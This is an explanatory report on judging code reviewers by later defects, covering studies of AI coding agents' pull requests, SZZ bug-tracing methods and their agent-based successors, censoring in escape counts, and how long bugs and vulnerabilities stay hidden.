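Fixes correspond more closely to escapes than modifications do. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (September 2026), Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett counted how often merged pull requests needed a fix within 30 days. They used AIDev's pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects that interest them.

The researchers first searched for pairs of pull requests in which the second might fix the first. The second had to merge into the same repository within 30 days, be labelled as a fix in AIDev, and change at least one of the same files, ignoring files such as changelogs that almost every pull request touches. Two of the researchers then read 50 of the pairs and judged whether the second pull request corrected something the first had introduced. They agreed with each other on 45. The AI model Claude Opus 4.8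 classified the other 4,716 pairs. One of the researchers checked 60 that it had classified as fixes and agreed with 54.

After this second step, more than four-fifths of the pull requests with a candidate fix had no verified one. Among agents' pull requests merged while the data covered both groups, 20.9% had a candidate fix and 3.68% (74 of 2,012) had a verified one. For people's pull requests, the figures were 14.7% and 2.34% (95 of 4,063). A team that links fixes to earlier work only by shared files will therefore blame many sound changes.

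Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones in the same repositories. The confidence interval was 1.10 to 2.39, so the true difference could be slight or more than twofold. Agents' code needed between one and two extra fixes per 100 merged pull requests. The researchers did not adjust this comparison for the size of the changes or the kind of work.

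They also found that the agent that wrote the original code opened 69.6% of the fixes to agent code, while people opened 89.1% of the fixes to human code. The reanalysis by Rahman and colleagues counted all commits that modified agent code, most of which were not fixes, and found that people made 87.7% of them. The results seem to conflict partly because the two studies measured different things, and probably also because they are biased in opposite directions.

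Rahman and colleagues identified an agent by the account that made the commit. Codex commits under its user's own account, so some of the work they credited to people was probably done by Codex. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes only among the pull requests in their dataset, which seems to contain nearly all the agents' pull requests but only a small sample of people's. AIDev has about eight human pull requests per repository for the first half of 2025. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) collected 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 popular Python repositories over a longer period. Only 9,428 came from agents, which leaves more than 400 others per repository.

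The human pull requests also stop on 28 June 2025, a month before the agents' do, and the dataset contains almost no human fixes after that date. More than half of the agent pull requests used to count who made the fixes had a 30-day period that ran past it. The 69.6% is therefore probably too high.

The missing pull requests could affect the main comparison too. People make most of the fixes to human code, so leaving out their pull requests hides a larger share of the fixes to human code than to agent code. As a rough illustration, suppose the dataset contained only half of people's fixes and the shares above were otherwise right. Adding the missing fixes would raise the rates to about 4.7% for agents and 4.4% for people, nearly closing the gap. The study is still the best evidence that agent code needs more early fixes, but the size of the difference is much less certain than the confidence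 interval suggests.

### Did the changes that needed fixing get less review?

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues then compared the agent pull requests that needed a verified fix with those that didn't. This comparison is directly relevant to whether a later fix is a sign of a weak review.

At first the answer seems to be yes. With all repositories pooled, the pull requests that needed fixing had spent slightly less time under review and had slightly fewer review items, such as comments. If you randomly picked one pull request that needed fixing and one that didn't, the first would be about 24 percentage points more likely to have fewer review items than the second than to have more. The researchers call this a small effect.

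When agent pull requests were compared within the same repository, the result for review items reversed. Between two that changed the same number of files, one with ten times the review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. (The researchers added one to every count, so nine items against none is a tenfold difference.) For a pull request with the average 4.5% chance of needing a fix, that would mean a chance of about 10%. Time under review no longer made a significant difference.

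The pooled result probably reflects differences between projects and tools more than differences between reviews. Rahman and colleagues note that Codex users normally check the agent's work before they open a pull request. These users may therefore leave little review on record. Codex also had a higher share of pull requests needing fixes than Copilot or Devin. Pooling the three could produce a link between light review and later fixes even if review made no difference within any project.

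Difficulty most likely explains the result within repositories, since harder changes attract more comments and also need more fixes. Commit counts support this explanation. Pull requests with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a fix, a much stronger link than for review items, and a pull request that takes many attempts to finish was probably difficult from the start. The researchers controlled for the number of files, but a change to one file can be trivial or extremely hard.

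Two other factors may contribute. Some revisions that reviewers ask for introduce new errors. Reviewers who have studied a change closely may also recognise a fault in it sooner, so they fix it within 30 days while similar faults elsewhere go unnoticed.

In these repositories, the agent changes that needed fixing had, if anything, received more recorded review than other changes of the same size. This is a problem for judging reviews by later fixes, because a manager who treated each fix as a sign of rubber-stamping would tend to suspect the wrong approvals. The result doesn't show that review causes errors or that skipping it is safe.

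### Reverts and bug-inducing changes

Reverts are rarer than modifications and more often a sign that something went wrong. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for traces of AI agents. Developers reverted 1.1% of the commits they attributed to Claude Code, compared with 1.6% of human commits. For Aider, an open-source coding assistant, the rates were 0.17% and 0.90%. Developers reverted OpenHands commits more often than human ones, at 1.38% against 1.03%. Khosravani and Mockus suggest this is because developers often use OpenHands in new projects, where experiments are common.

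The kind of work could also explain much of the difference for Claude Code. Bug fixes made up 55.4% of its commits, compared with 41.8% of people's commits in the same projects. A small fix to existing code may be less likely to need undoing than a new feature.

These are also commits rather than pull requests, and many may never have been reviewed, because Claude Code usually works in a developer's own editor or terminal and often commits directly. Undoing a change that nobody approved is not evidence of how well a reviewer did.

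Khosravani and Mockus also looked for *bug-inducing changes*, the earlier changes that bug fixes are traced back to. They used a simple version of the usual tracing algorithm, which found the previous commit to the same file for every bug fix by a person, and checked whether an agent had made that commit. They then divided the agents' share of these previous commits by their share of all commits in the project. If agents caused bugs in proportion to their commits, the ratio would be 1. It was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

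These ratios look very good for the agents, but the method probably makes the agents look better than they are. It counts only fixes that people made, so it leaves out any fixes that agents made to their own code, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents repair many of their own faults.

Timing may also lower the ratios if the researchers calculated the agent's share of commits over the project's whole history. For example, a project might have 1,000 human commits before it adopts an agent, then 250 from people and 250 from the agent, which gives the agent 16.7% of all commits. If bug fixes are a constant share of people's commits, only a fifth of the fixes come after the agent's arrival, and about half of those would follow an agent's commit. That is about 10% of all fixes, which divided by the agent's 16.7% share gives a ratio of 0.6, even if the agent's code is exactly as likely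 as people's to contain bugs.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people in popular Python repositories. The agents' pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs as people's, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Because the study started from merged pull requests, its result is closer to an escape rate than the figures for direct commits are. It doesn't support the idea that agent code introduces many more bugs, but it doesn't rule out a modest difference.

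### How the outcomes can disagree

In one study, agents' pull requests needed fixes more often than people's. In another, supervised agents' code lasted longer, and in a third, developers reverted Claude Code's commits less often than people's. These findings could all be correct.

One reason is that a fix may change very little code. If a pull request adds 500 lines and someone repairs two of them in the first week, it counts as one pull request that needed fixing. But 99.6% of its lines are still unmodified, and if nobody changes them later, the code will look durable. The length of follow-up also matters. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues stopped after 30 days. At about that point in the reanalysis, agent code was still changing slightly faster than human code, and the advantage of the supervised agents appeared only in later months.

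Code can also last because nobody needs to touch it. In the reanalysis, developers were slower to modify lines in test files and in files that the pull request had created, and the supervised agents' code had more of both. Rahman and colleagues took this into account and still found that the agents' code tended to last longer. But they couldn't measure everything that keeps developers away from code, such as whether anyone uses the feature or understands how it works.

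A team that discovers a fault can revert the whole change or fix the fault. If an agent can write the fix in a few minutes, the team may fix faults that once would have led it to revert the change. It would then make fewer reverts and more follow-up fixes, even if the same number of errors had got past its reviewers.

The studies also cover different tools and tasks. Codex opened 814,522 of AIDev's pull requests, but Khosravani and Mockus could attribute only 843 commits to it. Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests in AIDev and 850,157 commits in their data. The evidence on verified fixes is therefore mostly about Codex, Devin and Copilot, with only 63 pull requests from Claude Code. New features made up 43.0% of agents' pull requests in AIDev, compared with 29.4% of people's. If new features need more fixing than other work, this could explain some of the additional fixes.

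Some errors may not appear in any of these outcomes. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used SonarQube, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns, to scan 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents had written in Python repositories. SonarQube raised new warnings in 190 of the fixes (16%). Of the 1,190 warnings, 1,059 concerned maintainability problems, such as duplicated text or overcomplicated functions, and 48 concerned likely bugs. Almost half of those 48 were calls that gave a function the wrong number of arguments, which would normally crash the program when it reached that line. If no user ever runs that line, nobody will fix or revert the change.

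The scan could find these problems before anyone ran into them, but some of the warnings may be false alarms. Cynthia and colleagues also had no human code for comparison, so we can't tell whether people's bug fixes would have done better.

### Comparing authors is not comparing reviewers

All these studies compare code written by agents with code written by people, but none of them counted the errors that reviewers caught before the merge. Even a reliable difference in later fixes could therefore come from differences in the submitted code, the review, or the search for errors afterwards.

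If the figures from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues are right, an agent's pull request was about 1.59 times as likely to need a fix as a person's in the same repository. Assuming reviewers catch 60% of the errors in people's code, that ratio has several possible explanations. Reviewers may also catch 60% of the errors in agent code, with agents submitting 59% more errors per pull request. They may catch only about 36%, with agents and people submitting equally many errors. Or they may catch 70%, with agents submitting a little over twice as many. Developers may also watch agent code more closely after the merge, which would lead them to find more of its errors within 30 days, regardless of how well it was reviewed.

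When errors turn up later in agent code, it isn't always clear whose scrutiny they reflect. In most of the agent pull requests that Raida and Hou studied, one developer did all the reviewing, fixing and merging, and may also have written the agent's instructions. If the code later needs a fix, the cause could be a vague instruction or a missing test as easily as a careless approval.

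## How is a later defect traced to the approval that let it through?

To trace a defect to an approval, a team has to work back from the repair to the change that introduced the defect, and then from that change to whoever approved it. Researchers have been automating the first step for two decades, but the second still depends largely on judgement.

The standard method for the first step is SZZ, named after Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who published it in 2005. It starts from a commit that fixes a bug, which researchers usually recognise from a bug number or a word such as "fix" in the description. For each line that the fix deleted or changed, it then finds the earlier commit that last changed that line, using the `blame` command in Git, the usual version-control system. Researchers label those earlier commits bug-inducing.

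### Three changes to one line

Suppose change A adds a page showing each customer's average order, with the line `average=total/count`. If a customer has no orders, the count is zero and the page crashes. Six months later, change B tidies the spacing, so the line reads `average = total / count`. Then a customer with no orders opens the page, and change C replaces the line with `average = total / count if count else 0`.

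Starting from C, basic SZZ finds one changed line and traces it to B, the last change to that line before C. It therefore attributes the escape to the reviewer who approved B's added spaces instead of the reviewer who approved the unsafe division.

The developer could also have repaired the page by adding `if count == 0: return 0` above the division. That fix doesn't delete or change any existing lines, so there is no line to trace and the escape isn't counted. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) gives a similar example, a function that fails to validate its input.

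Later versions of SZZ skip changes to spacing and comments, and some also skip refactoring. These versions would pass over B and reach A, but they still can't trace a fix that only adds lines.

### How often tracing goes wrong

Some errors arise before the tracing starts. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which a third of bug reports were misclassified. If the "bug" was a request for a new feature, as at Mozilla, SZZ will flag code that had no defect. They also cite a finding that SZZ's output changes for 6% to 13% of fixes depending only on which algorithm identifies the lines that differ between two versions.

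Developers also tangle fixes with other work. Someone who repairs a crash may rename a variable and reword a help message in the same commit, and SZZ will trace all of those lines. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) lists tangled fixes as a known source of false results but doesn't measure how common they are. In one of its cases, a single commit had fixed two separate bugs.

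The largest losses come from the tracing itself. *AgenticSZZ* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,102 fixes from the Linux kernel and other open-source projects, all with causes that developers had identified. It checked where the 2,272 bug-inducing changes lay relative to the changes that `blame` returned.

| Where the bug-inducing change was | Share |
|---|---|
| Among the changes that `blame` returned | 57.2% |
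| Earlier in the history (like A in the example) | 10.3% |
| Later in the history, but before the fix | 17.7% |
| Not traceable, because the fix only added lines | 14.1% |
| On a parallel branch | 0.7% |

Even in the first row, `blame` returned several candidates more than a third of the time. It returned the right change and no others for only 823 of the 2,272 (36%).

For judging reviewers, wrong attributions matter as much as missed escapes. Kondo and colleagues ran basic SZZ on 79 fixes to Java programs. It flagged 186 changes, 52 correctly and 134 wrongly. In the escape formula, *a* allows for escapes that nobody traces to the right change, but not for the false ones that tracing adds to other reviewers' records. Those false escapes probably fall disproportionately on reviewers who handle a lot of routine tidying or look after files that people edit constantly.

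Checking one tracing method against another doesn't reveal such errors. Khosravani and Mockus, who found that agents' commits rarely came just before a bug fix, compared their simplified tracing with ordinary line-by-line SZZ on 357 cases. The two methods agreed 99% of the time on whether an agent or a person made the earlier change. But each attributed the change to an agent in 2% of cases or fewer, so they would have agreed about 97% of the time by chance. Both methods can also make the mistakes described above.

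### What AI agents improve

Kondo and colleagues then gave Claude Code a repository, the fix and a short request to find the commit that had introduced the bug, without telling it how to search. They first removed anything in the fix's description that pointed to the answer. Claude Code usually started by listing the history, often just the one-line descriptions of past commits, and then opened the promising commits. Only 1.3% of its Git commands were `blame`.

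On average, 77% of the changes the method flagged had caused the bug, compared with 28% for basic SZZ, and it found 78% of the true causes, compared with 66%. Each investigation took about 50 seconds and cost 17 cents, so a team could afford one for every bug it fixes.

Two other systems from 2026 give the agent more structure. One of them, AgenticSZZ, builds a map of related commits by working backwards from both the fix and the changes that `blame` returns, then lets a language model explore it. Shi and colleagues compared it with LLM4SZZ, the best method of 2025, using the same language model for both. AgenticSZZ found the cause of 1,468 bugs and LLM4SZZ found the cause of 1,176. The gain was greatest for bugs whose cause came earlier or later than the changes `blame` returned (125 found against 36), although AgenticSZZ still missed most of these bugs.

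*AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model five search tools and some advice from experience, such as to keep tracing when a commit only rearranged the code. In the example, that advice would take the model past B to A. When the fix only added lines, AgentSZZ found 64% of the causes, compared with 41% for LLM4SZZ. When the cause was outside the history of the files the fix changed, it found 37%, compared with 14%. In one such case, the fix was in a storage device's driver, but the bug came from a rewrite of a shared library four years earlier.

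The next table shows their overall results. "Right" is the share of the changes a method identified that were true causes, and "found" is the share of the true causes that it identified.

| Fixes from | Basic SZZ: right | Basic SZZ: found | AgentSZZ: right | AgentSZZ: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 45% | 58% | 79% | 71% |
| GitHub projects in C | 36% | 66% | 83% | 80% |
| GitHub projects in Java | 29% | 68% | 75% | 72% |
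| Apache projects | 25% | 44% | 72% | 45% |

The Apache projects are the exception. AgentSZZ produced far fewer false positives there but found hardly any more causes, and AgenticSZZ did no better than LLM4SZZ. Bugs in the Apache data more often have several causes, and AgentSZZ tends to identify only one. Apache fixes also tend to change more lines, which leaves more candidates.

Progress has nevertheless been rapid. Risse and Böhme report scores that combine the two kinds of accuracy. On the Linux data, the original SZZ scored 0.54, LLM4SZZ scored 0.64 twenty years later, and a simple agent of their own scored 0.81. Their agents probably hadn't just memorised the answers, because an earlier version also scored 0.81 on fixes published after its language model's training data ended.

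Results will probably be worse in everyday use, for three reasons. First, an agent's confidence is not a reliable sign that it is right. Lyu and colleagues examined 50 of AgentSZZ's mistakes, and it had reported high confidence in 40 of them, typically after settling on a plausible commit close to the right one. Second, most of the test cases come from fixes where developers had recorded which commit caused the bug. Developers probably do this more often when the cause is clear, so the cases may be easier than average. Third, all these tests start from a known bug fix, so they leave out errors in bug labels.

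The developers' own answers aren't fully reliable either. Kondo and colleagues examined the 22 cases in which Claude Code had disagreed with the developers at least once. Claude Code was wrong in six, the developers had named the wrong commit in seven, and the other nine had no single clear answer. Correcting or removing the doubtful cases raised Claude Code's combined score from 0.77 to 0.94. The new score is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers looked for alternative causes only where Claude Code had disagreed with the developers.

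### Code that was sound when the reviewer approved it

Once the team knows which change introduced the defect, it can usually find the pull request and its approvals easily. Before tracing the defect to an approval, the team should check whether the approved version contained the fault, since authors sometimes push commits after approval. Even if the reviewer saw exactly the code that later failed, that code may have been correct at the time.

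Kondo and colleagues describe a developer who renames a function but forgets to update some code that calls it. The fix corrects the call, so `blame` leads to whoever wrote the call, perhaps years earlier, and to a reviewer who approved working code. Only the reviewer of the renaming could have noticed the mistake. In the table from Shi and colleagues, 17.7% of bug-inducing changes came later than the changes that `blame` returned. In many of those cases, `blame` probably led to an approval given before the bug existed.

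Responsibility is harder to assign when both changes contributed. Suppose the page with the unsafe division was originally shown only to customers with at least one order, so it could never crash. A year later, change D opens it to everyone. The reviewer of A had approved a division that was safe wherever the program used it at the time, while the reviewer of D saw only a small change to a menu, because the division wasn't among the changed lines.

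In four of the nine unclear cases that Kondo and colleagues found, an earlier commit contained a hidden weakness, and a later one triggered it by changing how the program used the code. They ran the same test at different points in the history, and in all four cases it passed just before the later commit, failed after it, and passed again after the fix. In some of these cases the developers had blamed the later commit and Claude Code the earlier one, and in the others it was the reverse.

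The answer also depends on how the cause of a bug is defined. Lyu and colleagues instructed AgentSZZ not to count commits that merely expose an existing bug. Shi and colleagues describe a commit that reveals a bug elsewhere by changing a configuration setting, and they treat that commit as the cause. The escape is attributed to the reviewer of A under the first rule and to the reviewer of D under the second.

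If an escape is an error present at approval, the test that Kondo and colleagues used is a good way to identify one. The error was there to be found if the program already failed the test when the reviewer approved the change, and it arose later if the program passed. By this test, the reviewer of A would be cleared, unless A was meant as a general-purpose function that other developers would call with any input. In that case, the test should from the start include a customer with no orders.

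Two changes that work separately can also fail when merged. Suppose one developer changes a timeout setting from seconds to milliseconds and correctly updates every place that uses it. Meanwhile, a colleague adds a new feature that sets the timeout to 30, meaning seconds. Both pull requests work when the reviewers approve them, but once both are merged, the new feature times out after 30 milliseconds.

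AgentSZZ tells its model to choose between candidate commits by asking whether the bug would exist without each one. That test doesn't help here, because removing either change would prevent the bug. The order of events is more useful. If the change of units was already in the main code when the second reviewer approved the new feature, that reviewer could have noticed the mismatch. If both pull requests were still open, neither reviewer had much chance of noticing it, and the failure was in whatever process should have tested the combined code.

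### Several reviewers and several safeguards

Many teams require two approvals. When an error gets past both reviewers, counting it against each of them doesn't distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless partner.

Suppose 100 changes contain 20 errors, and each careful reviewer catches 60% of them. One careful reviewer working alone misses 8. Two who miss errors independently let through 3.2 on average. If one of the two instead approves everything unread, 8 errors get through and count against both reviewers. The careful reviewer's record then looks worse than it did with a careful partner, even though they read just as closely.

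When two reviewers approved the same change, a team could separate their performance only by comparing how each does with other partners. That comparison assumes both were reviewing the same thing. If one was assigned to check the database code and the other the page design, an error in a database query provides little evidence about the second reviewer.

AI and human reviewers often review the same change. Duma and colleagues found that among agent pull requests in popular repositories with any recorded review, 59% had only AI reviewers, 31% had both AI and human reviewers, and 10% had only human reviewers. When an error gets past both a person and an AI, the person may have missed it independently or may have trusted the code because the AI didn't flag a problem.

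The number of errors that reach users also depends on the tests and release checks that follow review. If 8 errors per 100 changes get past the reviewers and later tests stop 75% of them, 2 reach users. If someone then switches off some slow tests and the rest stop only 50%, 4 reach users. Incidents have doubled although the reviewers are working as well as before. SZZ will trace each repair to the change with the faulty line, so it will miss the change that switched off the tests.

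Reviewers share some responsibility for tests. Mozilla expects them to check that a change has appropriate ones, so a reviewer who accepted the average-order page without a test for zero orders missed a gap that was visible in the change. But the reviewer of a single change can't be expected to know that a suite elsewhere has stopped running. At Bashi, one security test ran only after the merge and new code went live automatically, so a flaw could have reached users before the test detected it. The late detection would come from how the team had arranged its checks, even if the reviewer had also missed the flaw.

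### Identifying the author

To find out whether reviewers let more errors through in agents' work than in people's, a team also has to know which changes came from agents, and the history often doesn't show this.

Khosravani and Mockus looked for Claude Code in four kinds of trace: a dedicated account, a signature in the commit's description, a label added to the developer's name, and configuration files. A search by account alone would have found only 28,154 (3.3%) of the 850,157 commits they attributed to it. They found the rest through signatures. The total is a lower bound because some commits carry no trace. Some signatures are on commits that a person wrote, listing Claude as co-author, so signatures don't show how much of the code the agent wrote.

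An undercount of this size can hide a real difference. For example, a team might have 1,000 agent changes with an escape rate of 6% and 1,000 human changes with a rate of 3%. If the team recognises only 33 of the agent changes, the other 967 are counted as human and raise the human group's apparent rate to 4.5%. The 33 recognised changes contain about two escapes, far too few for a reliable comparison.

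Searching only pull requests or only commits can miss agents' work. Khosravani and Mockus found that AIDev, which identifies agents by their pull requests, missed 79% of the repositories where commits showed developers using Claude Code. For Codex, searching commits found only 37 of the 84,704 repositories in AIDev. One reason is that many teams *squash* a pull request when they merge it, combining its commits into one, which can remove the agent's name from the history. A team tracing a defect in squashed code should check the original pull request before deciding whether a person or an agent wrote it.

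### Escapes with no review on record

A later defect often traces back to a pull request with no recorded review. Duma and colleagues reported that 61% of agent pull requests had no recorded review by either a person or an AI. Another 23% had been reviewed only by AI agents, so 84% had no recorded human participation.

This doesn't seem to be because people avoid agents' work in particular. In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, people took part in 30.1% of the agent ones and 30.8% of the human ones. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on people's. Such a comment shows that someone was present, but not that they had evaluated the code.

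When part of the review record is missing, what an escape shows depends on which part. If someone approved the change without commenting, the escape is some evidence that they didn't read it. Suppose a manager initially thinks the approver was equally likely to have read the code carefully or not at all. By the odds calculation used earlier for obvious and subtle errors, the escape of a defect that careful readers would catch 60% of the time raises the probability that the approver read nothing from 50% to 71%. If they would catch it 20% of the time, the probability rises only to 56%. The missing comments don't raise it further, because the manager's initial estimate already accounts for them.

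If nobody approved the change, there is no reviewer to judge. If the person who directed the agent read the code closely before merging it, the defect reflects how well they checked their own work. If nobody read the code, the defect reflects the decision to merge without review, which may have been reasonable for a low-risk change.

Teams should count changes merged without approval separately. Suppose a team merges 100 changes, 60 of them without approval, and later traces 5 defects to those 60 and 1 to the other 40. Its overall defect rate is 6%, but the rate for approved changes is 2.5%. Judging reviewers by the overall rate would blame them for five defects in changes they weren't asked to review.

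## How long must one wait before counting escapes?

Suppose 4 in every 100 approved changes are faulty, and people find 30% of the faults within a month of approval and 90% within a year. Changes approved a month ago then show 1.2 escapes per 100, and changes approved a year ago show 3.6. The same share of faulty changes got through review both times, but a manager who compares the two batches today would think the reviewers had become three times as good.

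The comparison can even hide a serious decline. If the reviewers let through 8 faulty changes per 100 last month, twice as many as before, the newer batch would have 2.4 known faulty changes per 100 and still look better than the older one. The two batches differ in *F*, the share of missed errors found so far, which starts at zero for every change and can only rise.

### Censoring and the Kaplan-Meier estimate

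The simplest remedy is to compare the batches at the same age. A month after approval, last year's changes also showed 1.2 escapes per 100. But a team that uses a 30-day count has to leave out every change approved in the last 30 days, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did for their main comparison of pull requests by agents and by people.

Those recent changes still contain some information, since a change that has gone ten days without a fix has at least survived that long. Statisticians call this *censoring*, meaning that observation ends before an error has appeared, though one may still appear later. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard method from medical statistics, counts each change for as long as it has been observed.

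Suppose a team has merged ten changes. One needed a fix on day 5 after merging and another on day 20. Two were merged ten days ago and have had no fix so far. The other six have gone more than 20 days without a fix.

Eight of the ten changes have no recorded fix, so the naive estimate of the share still unfixed after 20 days is 0.80. This treats the two recent changes as if they had lasted 20 days. Leaving them out gives 6 out of 8, or 0.75, but ignores that they passed day 5 without a fix.

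The Kaplan-Meier method works out, each time a fix occurs, what share of the changes then under observation got through without one:

- On day 5, all ten changes were under observation, and nine got through (9/10).
- On day 20, seven were under observation, because one had already needed a fix and two had dropped out at day 10. Six of the seven got through (6/7).

Multiplying the two gives 0.9 × 6/7 = 0.77, so the team should expect about 23% of such changes to need a fix within 20 days, compared with 20% by the naive count. The gap widens when more of the changes are recent, as in any team whose output is growing quickly.

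The method assumes that changes that drop out are no more likely to need a fix than those that remain. That would be wrong if, for example, the two changes had dropped out because the team deleted a troublesome module on day 10. The method can also mislead a team that has recently changed how it works. If the team adopted a new AI agent three months ago, the curve beyond three months comes only from work done before then.

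### How long real defects stay hidden

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has unusually good records because developers who fix a bug often add a tag naming the commit that introduced it. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) used these tags to measure how long 125,183 bugs lasted. The average was 2.1 years and the median 0.7 years. The average is much higher because 13.5% lasted more than five years.

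Vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker could exploit, last longer. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated the lifetimes of more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in 11 large open-source projects. The average was about four years. Project averages ranged from two years in Chromium, the browser on which Chrome is based, to almost nine in the network tool Tcpdump, and the average in the encryption library OpenSSL was seven.

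The lifetimes also closely followed an exponential distribution. This means that, among vulnerabilities that people eventually find, one that has been in the code for five years is about as likely to be found next month as one merged yesterday. The distribution can also be used to estimate how many of these vulnerabilities people find within a given time.

| Share found within | One month | One year | Five years |
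|---|---|---|---|
| Opening example | 30% | 90% | not specified |
| Linux kernel bugs | not reported | 57% | 86% |
| Vulnerabilities in 11 projects (from the fitted curve) | 2% | 22% | 70% |

Even these percentages are too high, because they leave out bugs that nobody has found yet. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of encryption libraries, describes its bug lifetimes as lower bounds for this reason.

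Qu's data also show how censoring can create a trend. Kernel bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, and those from 2022 lasted 0.8 years. But a bug from 2022 could not have lasted ten years by January 2026, when Qu collected the data. Qu considers it fairer to compare the share of bugs found within a year, which rose from 0% for 2010 to 69% for 2022. Some of that rise may be real, but it is hard to believe that nobody fixed any bug from 2010 within a year. More likely, few developers used the tags then, so the data include only the 2010 bugs that lasted until tagging became common.

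If a team counts escapes by the date of the fix, it has to wait for each bug to be fixed as well as found. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared 7,128 defects found after release with the same number found before it. The median time from opening a report to closing it was 25 days for post-release defects in C and C++ projects and 28 days in Java projects, compared with 14 days for pre-release defects in both. If a user reports a bug ten days after the merge and the fix takes another 25, a count that stops 30 days after the merge will miss it.

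Post-release defects also tended to be in older functions. If you randomly picked one defect of each kind from the C and C++ projects, the post-release one would be in the older function about 81% of the time. We can't infer from this how long the defects had been hidden, because a developer can add a new bug to an old function.

### Quick breakages and slow faults

A change that stops customers from logging in usually produces complaints within minutes. Design faults can take much longer to surface. A program that stores appointment times without a time zone may work correctly until the company opens an office abroad. Many security flaws cause no trouble in ordinary use, so nobody notices them until someone looks for them.

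One bug in Qu's data shows how narrow the conditions can be. In 2006, a developer fixing another fault in the kernel's network code introduced a memory leak, which remained until August 2025. To reproduce it, the developer who fixed it had to run a particular test script repeatedly for about 20 minutes.

The type of fault may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. In Qu's data, race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of two operations, lasted 5.1 years on average, compared with 2.2 years for attempts to use an empty pointer. Alexopoulos and colleagues, however, found no significant differences between types of vulnerability within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. They used broad categories and looked only at security flaws, while Qu sorted all kinds of bugs by keywords in commit descriptions. Qu also didn't account for which part of the kernel the bugs were in, which could matter a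 lot because average lifetimes ranged from 1.1 years in one part to 4.2 in another. Qu thinks this difference is probably due to how thoroughly each part is tested.

Early counts therefore favour reviewers who miss faults that take a long time to surface. Suppose two reviewers each let through 4 faults per 100 changes. The first reviewer's are all breakages, and users find 60% of them within a month and the rest within a year. The second reviewer's are all vulnerabilities, which may well be more dangerous but come to light at the rate in the table. After a month, the first reviewer has 2.4 escapes per 100 changes and the second has 0.08, so the second looks 30 times better. After a year, the figures are 4 and about 0.9.

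The time a fault takes to surface is also a poor measure of how easy it was to spot. A password printed in plain text may cause no trouble for years, while a subtle error in code that runs a million times a day might surface within an hour.

### What makes people find errors sooner

*F* also depends on who uses the code and how hard they look for faults. A fault in year-end accounting code will probably surface in January, whether a reviewer approved it the previous February or in December. Programmers seem to find their own mistakes fairly quickly. According to Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?*, a follow-up to Qu's analysis, kernel bugs lasted 0.88 years on average when the programmer who introduced them also fixed them, about a third as long as when someone else did.

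Suppose the team in the opening example installs better monitoring, which doubles the rate at which people find faults. The share still hidden after a month falls from 0.7 to 0.7², or 0.49, so people find 51% of the faults in the first month instead of 30%. The one-month escape rate rises from 1.2 to about 2.0 per 100. The reviewers appear 70% worse, although they are missing no more errors and users are better off.

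Better tools should also uncover old faults at first. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected this of fuzzing, which automatically feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. They thought the average age of newly found vulnerabilities would rise as fuzzers found the old ones, then fall as continuous fuzzing began to find new ones quickly. They saw neither effect in Linux's memory-related vulnerabilities between 2011 and 2020. One reason may be that fuzzing methods kept improving. For example, a researcher who had reported a batch of flaws in the kernel's USB code in 2017 found another batch in 2019.

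### Old bugs found by AI in 2026

Something closer to the expected surge happened in 2026. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025. Mozilla had found 271 of them with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic. The same search process found about 74 more, using that model or others, so AI found roughly four-fifths of the total.

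Mozilla published details of a small sample of these bugs, including a 15-year-old one in the code for a common page element and a 20-year-old one in the code that transforms XML documents. The sample was somewhat arbitrary, so it doesn't show the average age of the 423 bugs. But reviewers approved the changes that introduced these two bugs long before anyone had an AI agent to write code.

The records are better for curl, a data transfer tool built into billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in March 2026 that the average curl vulnerability was eight years old when someone reported it, and that a new one had set a record at 24.97 years. AISLE, a company with an AI tool for finding vulnerabilities, later reported one that had been in curl's releases since March 2001. Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* reports no confirmed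 exploitation of the flaws fixed in that release. A count of security incidents would therefore have missed all of these escapes.

By May 2026, curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg (2026) in *curl up 2026 summary*. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg announced that the release planned for 14 October was due to fix 22 vulnerabilities, compared with eight in April's release. He doesn't say in the announcement how people found the 22.

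A burst like this can occur even if recent review is no worse than before. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a year, and its reviewers let through 40 faults every year. People also find 40 faults in a typical year, some new and some old, while another 200 remain hidden. Then a new tool finds half of the hidden faults, so the team discovers 140 that year instead of 40. If it divides them by the year's 1,000 changes, its escape rate appears to jump from 4% to 14%, though its reviewers are missing no more faults than before. The next year, with fewer old faults left to find, the rate may drop below 4% even if review hasn't improved.

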